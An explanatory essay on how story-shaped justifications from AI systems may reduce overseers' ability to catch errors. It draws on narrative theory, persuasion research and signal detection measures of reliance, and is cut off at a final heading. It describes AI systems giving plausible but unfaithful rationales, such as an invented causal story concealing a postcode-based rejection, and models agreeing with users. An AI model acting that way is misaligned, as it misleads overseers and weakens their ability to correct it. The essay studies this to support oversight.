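# Story-shaped AI explanations and human oversight

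## What a story-shaped explanation is and what an overseer must do with it

Many AI systems, such as those that score loan applications or rank grant proposals, attach a written justification to what they recommend. A human overseer must then accept, reject or correct the system's output. Research on persuasion suggests that people object less to a message when they are absorbed in a story, a state psychologists call transportation. If the same holds for AI justifications, a system that justifies its recommendations with stories could make its overseers worse at catching its mistakes.

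A story-shaped explanation is a justification told as a sequence of events. It has an agent or case at its centre, causes that link the events, and an outcome. A prose rationale is any justification written in ordinary sentences, whether or not it tells a story.

The parts of the definition come from the theory of narrative. The novelist E. M. Forster contrasted "The king died and then the queen died" with a version in which the queen dies of grief, which explains why she died. The philosopher Noël Carroll held that a narrative needs causal links, while a chronicle needs only events in order about one subject. Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, doubts that causes are what makes a story. In an example he takes from Aristotle, a murderer dies when a statue of his victim falls on him. The first death doesn't cause the second, but the two make a good story because the second resolves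 the feeling that the first aroused. Velleman warns that an audience in that position "mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure." Causes stay in the definition because a justification has to support a decision, but Velleman's argument is a good reason to keep the outcome in it too. Communication researchers also include a character. In *(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling*, Dahlstrom and Scheufele (2018) describe a narrative message as one that follows someone who experiences events over time.

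AI research uses the word "narrative" more loosely. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, distinguish narratives from descriptions, which only list the factors behind a prediction. Their example is a 22-year-old renter who wants to borrow 3,632 euros for a car. The description ranks five factors with a number for each. The narrative starts with the size of the loan, which counts against the applicant, then presents age as an offsetting factor, adds the smaller factors and concludes "good credit risk". It has connecting words and a conclusion, but it describes no events, and its only sequence is the order in which it presents the factors. Cedro and Martens require four properties of a narrative: continuous structure, cause and effect, fluency and varied vocabulary. Any competent prose has the last two. The "narrative"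 explanations that Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* were likewise short prose rationales.

### One rejection in three forms

Suppose a repair workshop asks a city fund to pay for a year of training courses, and an AI system advises the grant officer to turn it down. The officer might read any of these:

| Form | Text |
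| --- | --- |
| Verdict only | Reject. |
| List of checkable claims | Reject. (1) The coordinator left in March. (2) The report on last year's grant arrived five months late. (3) The budget gives £6,000 to the coordinator's post, which cost £24,000 last year. |
| Story | In March the workshop lost the coordinator who ran its courses. With nobody in charge, the report on last year's grant arrived five months late. The committee, by now short of money, budgeted £6,000 for a post that had cost £24,000 the year before. Nobody will stay long on that pay, and the courses will stop before the year is out. Reject. |

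The verdict alone is recommendation-only advice, which many papers call "black-box" advice. Joining the three claims with "moreover" would make the list a prose rationale but not a story.

Now suppose the recommendation is wrong. A note on the last page of the application records that a charity will pay the coordinator for nine months of the year, so £6,000 covers the other three months at the old rate. The list leaves the gap between the two figures unexplained, and an officer who wonders about it may turn to the notes. The story attributes the gap to a shortage of money, so the low figure no longer looks odd. The story is false, even though every fact it shares with the list is true, because nothing supports that explanation. The link between the coordinator's departure and the late report is also unsupported, since if the report was due in January, the delay began before anyone left.

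### What the overseer has to do

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. It requires people to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, where a human takes over once the system fails. The second is error detection, where the overseer spots inadequate output and decides whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, where the overseer intervenes on bad output and leaves good output alone well enough that human and machine together outperform either alone.

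The grant officer's job is, at a minimum, to detect errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on doing this reliably, and they count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones. An officer can read the application first, reach a view and compare it with the system's, or can read the system's justification and look for faults in it. The second method is quicker and will tempt anyone with sixty files to review, but it leads the officer to see the case through the text that the system supplied.

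### Plausible and faithful explanations

That text may have little to do with how the system reached its recommendation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this distinction. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and it doesn't require the answer to be right, since a system can accurately report its reasons for a bad answer. If the grant system marked the workshop down because its postcode resembles those of past rejections, the story about the coordinator would be plausible but unfaithful. An officer who verified every fact in that story would learn nothing about the postcode. A faithful explanation would mention the postcode, so the officer could see the fault.

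*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt the explanations that language models write for their own answers. A model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to any record of how it produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can change the answer. Models also tend to agree with their users, which makes an explanation more welcome but not more accurate. In other systems, a separate model explains the decision. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model makes the prediction, a statistical method estimates how much each input contributed, and a language model turns the largest contributions into prose. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the last step can distort a faithful set of numbers by leaving things out or inventing causal claims.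 This is a particular risk when the explanation is a story, because stories need causal claims and the numbers don't contain any.

Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions. A common proxy is to delete the words an explanation cites and see whether the output changes. Language models sometimes still predict the sentiment of a review after experimenters remove every word that carries sentiment. In that case, an explanation that cited those words was probably unfaithful, although Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that deletions make text unnatural and can themselves affect the model's behaviour.

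Readers also add connections. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied the reasoning that models write out before answering simple arithmetic problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed sentence. Eighty participants then tried to pick the sentence that mattered from four candidates, and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test is somewhat unfair to them. In the paper's own illustration, the sentence that matters is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which affects what the model writes next but which few people would call a reason for it. Still, participants were poor at judging which sentences the model had used, even though nobody had written the texts as stories.

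Experiments with real decisions are needed to measure how much any of this harms oversight, but *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) already reports that users caught fewer wrong answers when they found the explanations more convincing.

### The hypothesis as a chain

The case against story-shaped explanations depends on three claims: story form reduces counterarguing (the objections a reader thinks of while taking in a message), less counterarguing leads to fewer checks, and fewer checks lead the overseer to accept more errors. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

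To show that story form lowers counterarguing, an experimenter has to keep the facts and the recommendation the same, change the form, and record objections, for instance by asking readers to write down their thoughts. Comparing a story with a verdict given without reasons mixes the effect of having reasons with the effect of their form. Comparing it with a list is also a problem, because the grant story contains causal links that the list lacks. Unless the list states those links too, the result reflects the links and the form together. Studies of public information have the same problem. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* reports that the "narrative" texts in such experiments often also differ from the comparison texts in emotional language or in how many risks and benefits they mention.

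Objecting and checking are separate acts. An officer can think "that seems harsh" and sign anyway, or have no objection and open the budget notes because the office checklist requires it. To test whether the two are linked, researchers would need to count the documents officers open, the sums they redo and the questions they send to the applicant. It would be better still to change the amount of counterarguing directly, for example by having half the officers write down one objection to each recommendation, and see whether they then check more.

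To measure how checking affects the number of errors an overseer accepts, an experimenter needs cases with known right answers, enough wrong recommendations among them, and errors that a check could expose. For example, an officer who stops reading budget notes will wrongly approve the workshop's rejection, while no longer rereading the applicant's address makes no difference.

Even if separate studies, such as one on students reading health leaflets and another on radiologists at work, supported all three claims, the chain linking the claims would still be an inference. One experiment that varied the form of the explanation and measured objections, checks and accepted errors in the same people would be stronger evidence. It could also distinguish the chain from other causes of the same result. *Rhetorical XAI* (Liu, Su and Lease, 2025) treats AI explanations as designed arguments that persuade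 through logic, the credibility of the source and emotion. A story might raise acceptance by making the system seem competent, without changing how much people object. It might also help the overseer. The grant story gives an order of events, so an officer who remembers that the report was due in January could notice if that order is wrong.

### Measuring whether the overseer catches errors

However the overseer reaches a decision, the outcome that matters is which of the AI's recommendations they accept. Reliance is the share of cases in which the overseer follows the AI's advice. Over-reliance is following that advice when it is wrong. Discrimination is how well the overseer tells right advice from wrong, regardless of how often they accept advice overall.

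A hypothetical example shows why all three are necessary. A reviewer makes 100 decisions, each with two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. The AI advises correctly on 80 of them. When the AI gives no reasons, the reviewer follows 85% of its right advice and 55% of its wrong advice. When it gives reasons, the reviewer follows 90% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice.

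| | Without reasons | With reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice followed, of 80 | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed, of 20 | 11 | 15 |
| Errors caught, of 20 | 9 | 5 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 77 | 77 |
| Reliance | 79% | 87% |

Accuracy is 77% both times because the four extra correct acceptances cancel the four extra errors. The reviewer now misses three errors in four, but anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the reasons made no difference. The numbers are hypothetical, but Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which reliance rose on both right and wrong advice and accuracy did not change meaningfully.

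Signal detection theory, which began as a way to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, puts figures on the difference. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice by counting acceptance of right advice as a hit and acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. The model supposes that each recommendation leaves the overseer with some impression of how sound it is, that right advice makes a stronger impression on average, and that the overseer accepts whatever passes a threshold. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate,

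$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The quantity *d′* measures discrimination, and zero means that the overseer cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. The criterion *c* locates the threshold, and a negative value means a leaning towards acceptance. For the reviewer without reasons, *z*(0.85) is about 1.04 and *z*(0.55) about 0.13, so *d′* is 0.91 and *c* is −0.58. With reasons, *d′* falls to 0.61 and *c* moves to −0.98.

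The lower threshold and the poorer discrimination both reduce the number of errors caught, and we can separate their effects with the formulas. If the reviewer had accepted the same 90% of right advice but kept the old discrimination of 0.91, they would have followed about 64% of the wrong advice, caught about 7 errors and made about 79 correct decisions. So each change accounts for roughly half of the drop from 9 errors caught to 5.

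Published figures need some care because researchers define a hit differently. Berger and colleagues calculate their rates only from cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) counts catching an error as the hit, which leaves *d′* unchanged and reverses the sign of *c*. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), a hit is a correct "yes" to the task itself, so the criterion describes how much evidence people wanted before saying yes, with or without advice. Benk and Miller also found that the threshold shifted while accuracy stayed equal. Small samples also cause problems. A reviewer who accepts all five wrong recommendations they see has a false-alarm rate of 1, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds a half to the count and one to the total, giving 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92.

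A lower threshold is not always a fault, because the best threshold depends on how often the advice is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If every mistake were equally harmful, the reviewer without reasons would do best with *c* near −1.5, accepting almost every recommendation, right or wrong, and making about 81 correct decisions. If accepting a wrong recommendation did four times the harm of rejecting a right one, the best *c* would be zero. The reviewer would then catch 13 or 14 of the 20 errors but also reject 26 right recommendations.

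## Theories of why stories meet less resistance

The claim that stories reduce counterarguing comes from research on novels, films and television drama, which people mostly choose for pleasure. Whether it extends to a grant officer who reads an AI system's rejection as part of the job depends on what makes stories persuasive. If stories persuade through absorption or sympathy for a character, most AI explanations will have little of either, but if they persuade by being easy to read or giving a tidy chain of causes, even a few dry sentences could do the same.

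### Absorption in the story

The psychologist Richard Gerrig (1993) compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses access to parts of the world left behind and comes back changed. Green and Brock (2000) turned this comparison into a theory of persuasion in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. In their account, transportation combines attention, mental imagery and feeling directed at the events of the story. A transported reader may not notice someone walking into the room and, more importantly for persuasion, may not think of facts that contradict the story.

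Attention that a reader gives to the story can't be used to recall other knowledge. Imagery makes the events feel more like the reader's own experience, and direct experience strongly shapes attitudes. Feeling attaches the reader to the characters, and a likeable character can make a belief more convincing, much as a trusted expert can in an argument.

Green and Brock explain why objections should become rarer by drawing on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who proposed that people believe what they read by default and need extra effort to disbelieve it. Absorbed readers are less able to make that effort because their attention is occupied, and less willing because it would interrupt the story. They also get few prompts to be critical, since stories often imply their conclusions without stating them and are usually presented as entertainment. If the grant officer became absorbed in the story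 of the workshop's decline, they would be less likely to remember that charities sometimes pay part of a salary, and less inclined to stop and look for a note about such a payment.

In Green and Brock's experiments, more transported readers agreed more with the beliefs a story implied, but later work complicates the idea that these readers lose touch with the real world. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) reviews evidence that attention to a film rises at suspenseful moments and falls between them. It also cites a study in which more transported people thought more about themselves and the real world, which would be surprising if transportation made facts inaccessible. Such people might still be persuaded because stories tend to call up memories that agree with them. When a reader's experience contradicts the story, absorption breaks and the reader may become critical. An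 officer who had once managed a workshop's budget might therefore resist the grant story better than a new recruit would.

### Weighing arguments

Green and Brock contrasted their theory with the standard models of persuasion, including Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message and testing them against what one already knows. People elaborate more when they are able and motivated to, and strong arguments then persuade them much better than weak ones. Otherwise they rely on cues such as whether the speaker is an expert. The grant officer could elaborate by asking whether a low salary budget is a good reason to expect the courses to stop. At the end of a long day, the officer might notice only that the system gave three reasons and seemed thorough.

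Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, extended the elaboration likelihood model to entertainment that carries a message, such as a soap opera with a storyline about contraception. In the original model, people scrutinise a message more when it affects their own interests, but this matters much less in the extended model because people readily become absorbed in lives far removed from theirs. The important factors are the storyline's appeal, the production quality, how unobtrusive the persuasive purpose is and how much the characters resemble the audience. Someone absorbed in the story and its characters has little opportunity to argue with its message.

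If readers absorbed in a story don't test its arguments, the quality of those arguments should matter little. Schreiner, Appel and colleagues describe this prediction and one proposed reason for it, that absorbed readers have too little working memory left to evaluate arguments. Krause and Rucker (2020) reason in *Strategic Storytelling* that readers who scrutinize less object less to weak facts but also give strong facts less credit. A story should therefore make weak facts more persuasive and may make strong ones less so. For an overseer, this would be worse than a general increase in trust. If wrong recommendations usually rest on weaker reasons, stories would make right and wrong advice seem more alike, and the overseer would be less able to tell them apart.

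### Several kinds of resistance

The communication researcher Emily Moyer-Gusé argued in 2008 that different features of a story overcome different kinds of resistance to persuasion. People who notice an attempt to influence them may push back to protect their freedom to choose, which psychologists call reactance. A drama can avoid this by showing what happens to someone without giving advice. People also avoid messages they expect to dislike, but may watch an enjoyable programme on the same subject. People who believe a danger doesn't apply to them may reconsider when it happens to a character like them. She expected viewers to counterargue less when they are transported into the story or identify with a character, which means temporarily taking on that character's perspective and goals.

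Most of this has little to do with oversight, because the grant officer knows that the system is recommending something, has to read the recommendation and is in no personal danger. Only the part about counterarguing applies, though the officer may also feel some resentment at taking instructions from a machine.

Evidence that stories reduce counterarguing is mixed. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2010), in *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program*, tested the idea with a drama about unplanned pregnancy. Viewers who identified with the characters counterargued less, as predicted, but viewers who were more transported by the story counterargued more. Green and Appel suggest this may be because absorbed people argue with a character who behaves badly while accepting the story's message.

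The same thing could happen with AI explanations, so an experimenter would need to record what each objection was about. An officer who thinks "they should have replaced the coordinator at once" is objecting to what the workshop did, which will probably make the officer more willing to reject the application.

### Easy reading and the feeling of understanding

Stories may also persuade because they are easier to follow, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) lists what people consider when they judge whether a claim is true: whether it fits what they know, is coherent, has evidence behind it, is accepted by others and comes from a credible source. They can check these things carefully or judge by how easy the claim was to process. The shortcut often works because familiar and coherent claims are easier to process, but clear type and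 polished wording make false claims easier to process too.

In *Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand*, Bullock, Shulman and Huskey (2021) played recordings about caffeine overdose to about 500 students. Some heard a story about a character who falls ill. Others heard a version resembling a fact sheet, with no character or plot and with its paragraphs numbered and shuffled. Students found the story slightly easier to follow, and those who found a message easier to follow were generally more persuaded by it. But the story was no more persuasive than the fact sheet on any of the five measures, and students rated the fact sheet as slightly more persuasive (5.60 against 5.38 on a seven-point scale).

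An explanation can also leave people thinking they understand something when they don't. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) studied what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and then rated themselves again. After trying to explain the mechanisms, they rated their understanding lower than they had at the start. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one cause of the illusion is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works.

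The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, procedures or film plots. Film plots are stories, so story form alone is unlikely to produce the illusion. Any explanation that seems to show how something works might produce it, including the grant story, which seems to show how low pay will end the courses.

Rozenblit and Keil asked about knowledge that people thought they already had, whereas an overseer reads an explanation supplied by someone else. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that learners are especially prone to the illusion when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. Both suggestions are plausible, but Rozenblit and Keil's procedure did not test them.

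Causal links also seem to make individual statements more believable. Green and Appel describe research by Dahlstrom in which people were more likely to believe a statement in a story if it changed later events than if it had no effect on the plot. The difference lasted two weeks and did not depend on how transported people were by the story.

### Detail and probability

Each cause that the grant story adds to the listed facts is one more thing that could be false. Under the conjunction rule of probability, two things can never be more likely to be true together than either is alone:

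$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people readily break this rule, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% of 142 students chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller".

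Linda's case depends on her resemblance to a type of person, but other problems in the paper depend on causes, which makes them closer to AI explanations. In one, 115 students judged a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, and so could not help explain the heart attack, only 29% made the error.

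Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students ranked how likely the police were to reach certain conclusions about a convicted smuggler. One group considered the conclusion that he had killed an employee, and another considered the conclusion that he had done so to stop the employee from talking. The second group ranked its conclusion as more likely than the first group ranked the killing alone.

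Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%, while another put the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%. Each forecaster saw only one version. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody could therefore have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

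Some critics reply that "probable" has several everyday meanings, and errors become much rarer when the question asks how many people out of a group fit each description. If the critics are right, many of these people were judging how believable an account was and made no logical error. An overseer who accepts recommendations because their explanations are believable would still accept too many of them.

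Small doubts build up quickly over several steps. Suppose an explanation has five independent steps, each with a 0.9 probability of being true. The probability that all five are true is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.59$$

so about two in five such explanations contain at least one false step. The steps of a story are rarely independent. If they tend to be true together, the figure can be higher than 0.59, but never higher than the 0.9 for a single step. If 0.9 is instead the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones are true, the result is 0.59 again, however closely the steps are connected.

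The recommendation's chance of being right may still be higher than 59%, because the workshop might deserve rejection even if the story about its coordinator is false. A fact that the officer can verify may also be good evidence for rejecting it. But when some of the story's steps are guesses, it is a mistake to treat their coherence as further evidence. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a lawyer fills in unknown facts, such as a motive, which makes the case more coherent but can only make it less probable. A language model can write such guesses as fluently as it writes facts.

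### Which theories fit a short, dry rationale

Most AI explanations are much plainer than the grant story. A typical one might read: "The coordinator's post is underfunded, which will make it hard to fill, so the courses are unlikely to run all year." *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) defines transportation by empathy with characters and imagination of the plot. The example about the courses has nobody to empathise with and almost nothing to picture, so transportation can hardly explain any effect it has, and neither can identification, which also needs a character.

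The overseer's task also makes absorption less likely. Green and Appel report that people are less transported when they read with another task in mind, such as looking for difficult words, and an overseer is supposed to be looking for errors. They also doubt that transportation is the main reason stories persuade when the stories rely on explicit claims, as AI explanations nearly always do.

The other accounts don't need a character or a scene. The sentence about the post is easy to read, seems to show how the failure will come about, and connects its claims with plausible causes. The original elaboration likelihood model also applies. An officer with sixty files could take the mere presence of reasons as a cue that the system had assessed the case properly. A prose rationale would then raise acceptance whether or not it resembled a story.

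Experimenters could distinguish between the theories by changing one thing at a time. The table shows the main expected effect of each change on the officer's acceptance of the recommendation.

| Change | If absorption persuades | If easy reading persuades | If a feeling of understanding persuades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the coordinator's last day in vivid detail | Rises | Little change | Little change |
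| Print the same text in a slightly blurred typeface | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Add a plausible but unsupported cause to a list of facts | Little change | Little change | Rises |
| After reading, have the officer explain step by step how the facts lead to the predicted failure | Little change | Little change | Falls |

The typeface test may not give a clear answer. Green and Appel cite an advertisement that transported readers more when its type was blurred, perhaps because the readers made more effort.

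The prediction about explaining comes from experiments by Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman. People who had to explain in detail how a policy would work became less confident that they understood it, and their views became more moderate. Listing reasons for their preferences did not have these effects. If a feeling of understanding misleads overseers, requiring them to list their reasons for accepting each recommendation may help little.

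The theories also predict changes in different measures of oversight. A language model writes equally smooth prose for right and wrong advice, so easy reading should mainly lower people's threshold for accepting advice. Absorption in a story should also make them worse at telling right advice from wrong, if Krause and Rucker are right about weak and strong facts. A false feeling of understanding should harm oversight most where the system is wrong and an invented cause conceals the gap, as in the grant story.

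Another test would be to hold officers responsible for their mistakes. In the original elaboration likelihood model, people examine arguments more closely when they have a personal stake, so this should help officers catch more errors in a dry rationale. If Slater and Rouner are right that personal relevance matters little to someone absorbed in a story, it would help much less when the explanation is a gripping story.

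## Persuasion experiments that compare stories with arguments

A grant officer who reads an AI system's justification will get reasons of some kind, so the relevant question is whether those reasons persuade more when they form a story. Many of the best-known experiments on stories don't test this. Some compare a story with no message, and others compare readers who felt absorbed in a story with readers of the same story who didn't. In the few dozen experiments that compare a story with another kind of message, the story usually has a small advantage, but it has hardly any when the outcome is what people believe to be true.

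### Green and Brock's experiments

Much of the later work on absorption starts from four experiments that Green and Brock ran with students at Ohio State University. In the first three, students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story adapted from a true account in Sherwin Nuland's *How We Die*. In the story, a student goes to a shopping mall with her little sister, and a psychiatric patient stabs the child to death. A reader could easily conclude that malls are dangerous and that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, though the story argues for neither.

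To measure transportation, Green and Brock wrote 15 statements that readers rate from 1 to 7, so totals range from 15 to 105. Some statements concern attention ("I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative"; agreeing with this one lowers the total), some concern feelings, and four concern how vividly the reader pictured the characters. When Green and Brock replaced the murder in a story with a clown blowing bubbles, the average total fell from about 74 to 62, so the scale responds to how gripping a text is.

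In the first experiment, 97 students read the story, answered questions about their beliefs and then filled in the scale. Green and Brock split them at the median score. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were somewhat more common (11.4 against 10.3 on an index from 2 to 16). They also favoured restricting psychiatric patients' freedom more, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The two halves did not reliably differ on whether the world is just. Some students read the story labelled as fiction and others as a newspaper report, but the label made no difference to absorption and almost none to beliefs.

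These results are correlations. Green and Brock did not control how absorbed people were, so the two halves may have differed in other ways. Perhaps people who already feared violence found the story more gripping. To check, Green and Brock recorded the beliefs of 50 students five to nine weeks before giving them the story. Earlier beliefs did not predict absorption, but absorption predicted how much some beliefs changed. Other explanations remain possible. For example, cooperative students might report more absorption and also give the answers the story seems to call for.

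Green and Brock also wanted to know what readers were thinking. Researchers usually ask people to list their thoughts, then classify each as favourable or unfavourable. These students wrote things like "Horrifying" and "The sister will be emotionally scarred for life", which fit neither category. For the second experiment, Green and Brock invented a task in which 69 students went back to the story after answering the other questions and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages each, and the less absorbed half between 10 and 11.

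Circling false notes is closer to an overseer's job than any other task in these experiments, but the result is hard to interpret. It is another correlation, and noticing implausible details could be what keeps a reader from becoming absorbed. The students also did the circling after they had read the story, so it doesn't show which objections they had while reading. The story came from a true account, and Green and Brock counted the circles without an answer key, so nobody knows whether the less absorbed students found real faults or just had a lower threshold for calling something false.

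Green and Brock also tried to manipulate absorption. In the second experiment, they asked some students to imagine themselves as the older sister, as an actor would, and others to look for words too hard for a fourth grader (aged nine or ten). The instructions barely changed absorption and did not change beliefs. In the third experiment, with 274 students, the acting instructions had no effect, but the more absorbed students again held beliefs closer to the story's.

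The fourth experiment, with 258 students, succeeded. It used a milder story, "Two Were Left", in which a starving boy and his dog drift on an ice floe and neither attacks the other. Some students read it normally and others searched it for difficult words. On a seven-point index of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, students who read the story normally averaged 4.86, those who searched it for difficult words averaged 4.65, and those who had read an unrelated story or none averaged 4.50.

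This comparison is better evidence of cause and effect, because Green and Brock set the instructions themselves. Searching for words lowered absorption by about five points and cut the story's effect on beliefs by more than half, from 0.36 points above the control groups to 0.15. But word-searching may do more than reduce absorption, because the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant when Green and Brock controlled for how well students remembered the story. They report no false-note results for this experiment, so their only evidence that absorbed readers find fewer faults is the correlation in the second experiment.

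None of the four experiments included an argument for comparison. Green and Brock thought an explicit argument might persuade better at first, but that stories would have the advantage later because their effects would last longer.

### Stories against no message and against other messages

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Those on stories usually report either a correlation, *r*, or the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, *d*. For two groups of equal size,

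$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

so a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations.

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) mostly compared people who received a story with people who received no message or an unrelated one. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) compared stories about health with other health messages. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) also compared stories with other messages, but used only experiments that measured effects both immediately and later. The newest of these meta-analyses, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), made both comparisons for radio, television and film, using experiments published between 2009 and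 2020. *Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) looked at how much people resisted a message.

| Story compared with | Meta-analysis | Evidence | Difference (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No message or an unrelated one | Braddock and Dillard | 37 results on beliefs | 0.35 |
| No message or an unrelated one | Braddock and Dillard | 40 results on attitudes | 0.39 |
| No message or an unrelated one | Rahmani and colleagues | 63 comparisons, all outcomes | 0.24 |
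| A non-story message | Shen and colleagues | 25 studies, all outcomes | 0.13 |
| A non-story message | Oschatz and Marker | 14 studies, immediate effects | 0.14 |
| A non-story message | Rahmani and colleagues | 14 comparisons, all outcomes | 0.23 (not significant) |
| A non-story message | Ratcliff and Sun | 9 studies of resistance | −0.21 |

A difference of 0.14 means the average person who received the story was more persuaded than about 56% of those who received the other message, where 50% would mean no difference. Rahmani and colleagues' estimate is larger, but its margin of error runs from −0.13 to 0.60, so it is compatible with stories having no advantage. Comparing a story with no message is like testing the grant story against a bare "Reject", so it doesn't isolate the effect of story form.

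The advantage of stories mostly disappears when researchers measure beliefs, the outcome closest to an overseer's judgement that a recommendation is right. Oschatz and Marker found an immediate advantage for stories of 0.17 for attitudes and 0.16 for intentions, but only 0.02 for beliefs. Rahmani and colleagues also found a difference close to zero for beliefs, with a wide margin of error. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influenced intentions more. They suggest that stories and intentions both have more to do with feeling.

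Freling and colleagues reached a related conclusion in a 2020 meta-analysis. Anecdotes had more influence than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because their own health was at stake, and less when they weren't. Accepting a recommendation involves acting as well as believing, so the results on intentions still matter for oversight. But an officer deciding on a stranger's application has less at stake than a patient deciding whether to have a cancer test.

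AI explanations are usually written, and the evidence on written stories conflicts. Shen and colleagues found significant effects for audio and video but not for print. Oschatz and Marker estimated a larger immediate effect for print (0.23) than for audio and video (0.08), though the difference could be due to chance. Braddock and Dillard found that the medium made no difference.

### Resistance and absorption

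Ratcliff and Sun's reported reduction in resistance is the most direct support for the claim that story form lowers counterarguing. The reduction is small, and resistance includes reactance as well as counterarguing. They also combined 25 studies that related people's engagement with a story to their resistance, and found a correlation of −0.13, so engagement accounts for less than 2% of the variation in resistance.

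van Laer and colleagues combined 132 results from 76 articles, all of which measured transportation. People who were more transported held attitudes (*r* = 0.44) and beliefs (*r* = 0.26) closer to the story's, and had fewer critical thoughts (*r* = −0.20). The figure for critical thoughts comes from only seven results, and Green and Brock's circling task is among the measures they counted. These are correlations with self-reported absorption, so the doubts about Green and Brock's first three experiments apply to them too.

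If stories persuade through absorption (also called transportation), story form should increase absorption, and absorption should increase persuasion. Oschatz and Marker tested this with the seven studies that had measured both. The path coefficient was 0.21 from story form to absorption and 0.05 from absorption to persuasion. Their product gives an indirect effect of 0.01, compared with 0.13 for the direct effect of story form. Absorption therefore explained less than a tenth of the story's advantage, although seven studies are too few for a firm estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the advantage comes from something else, such as easy reading or plausible causes, which a dry AI justification could also have.

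Another proposed reason is that audiences don't notice that a story is trying to persuade them. If so, dramas made to change people's minds might work less well than dramas made to entertain, but Rahmani and colleagues found nearly identical effects, 0.23 and 0.24. This is weak evidence because the two groups of studies covered different topics and researchers more often tested the purpose-made dramas in the field. Still, it gives little reason to expect an AI system's story to be harmless just because the officer knows its purpose.

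### Weak facts and strong facts

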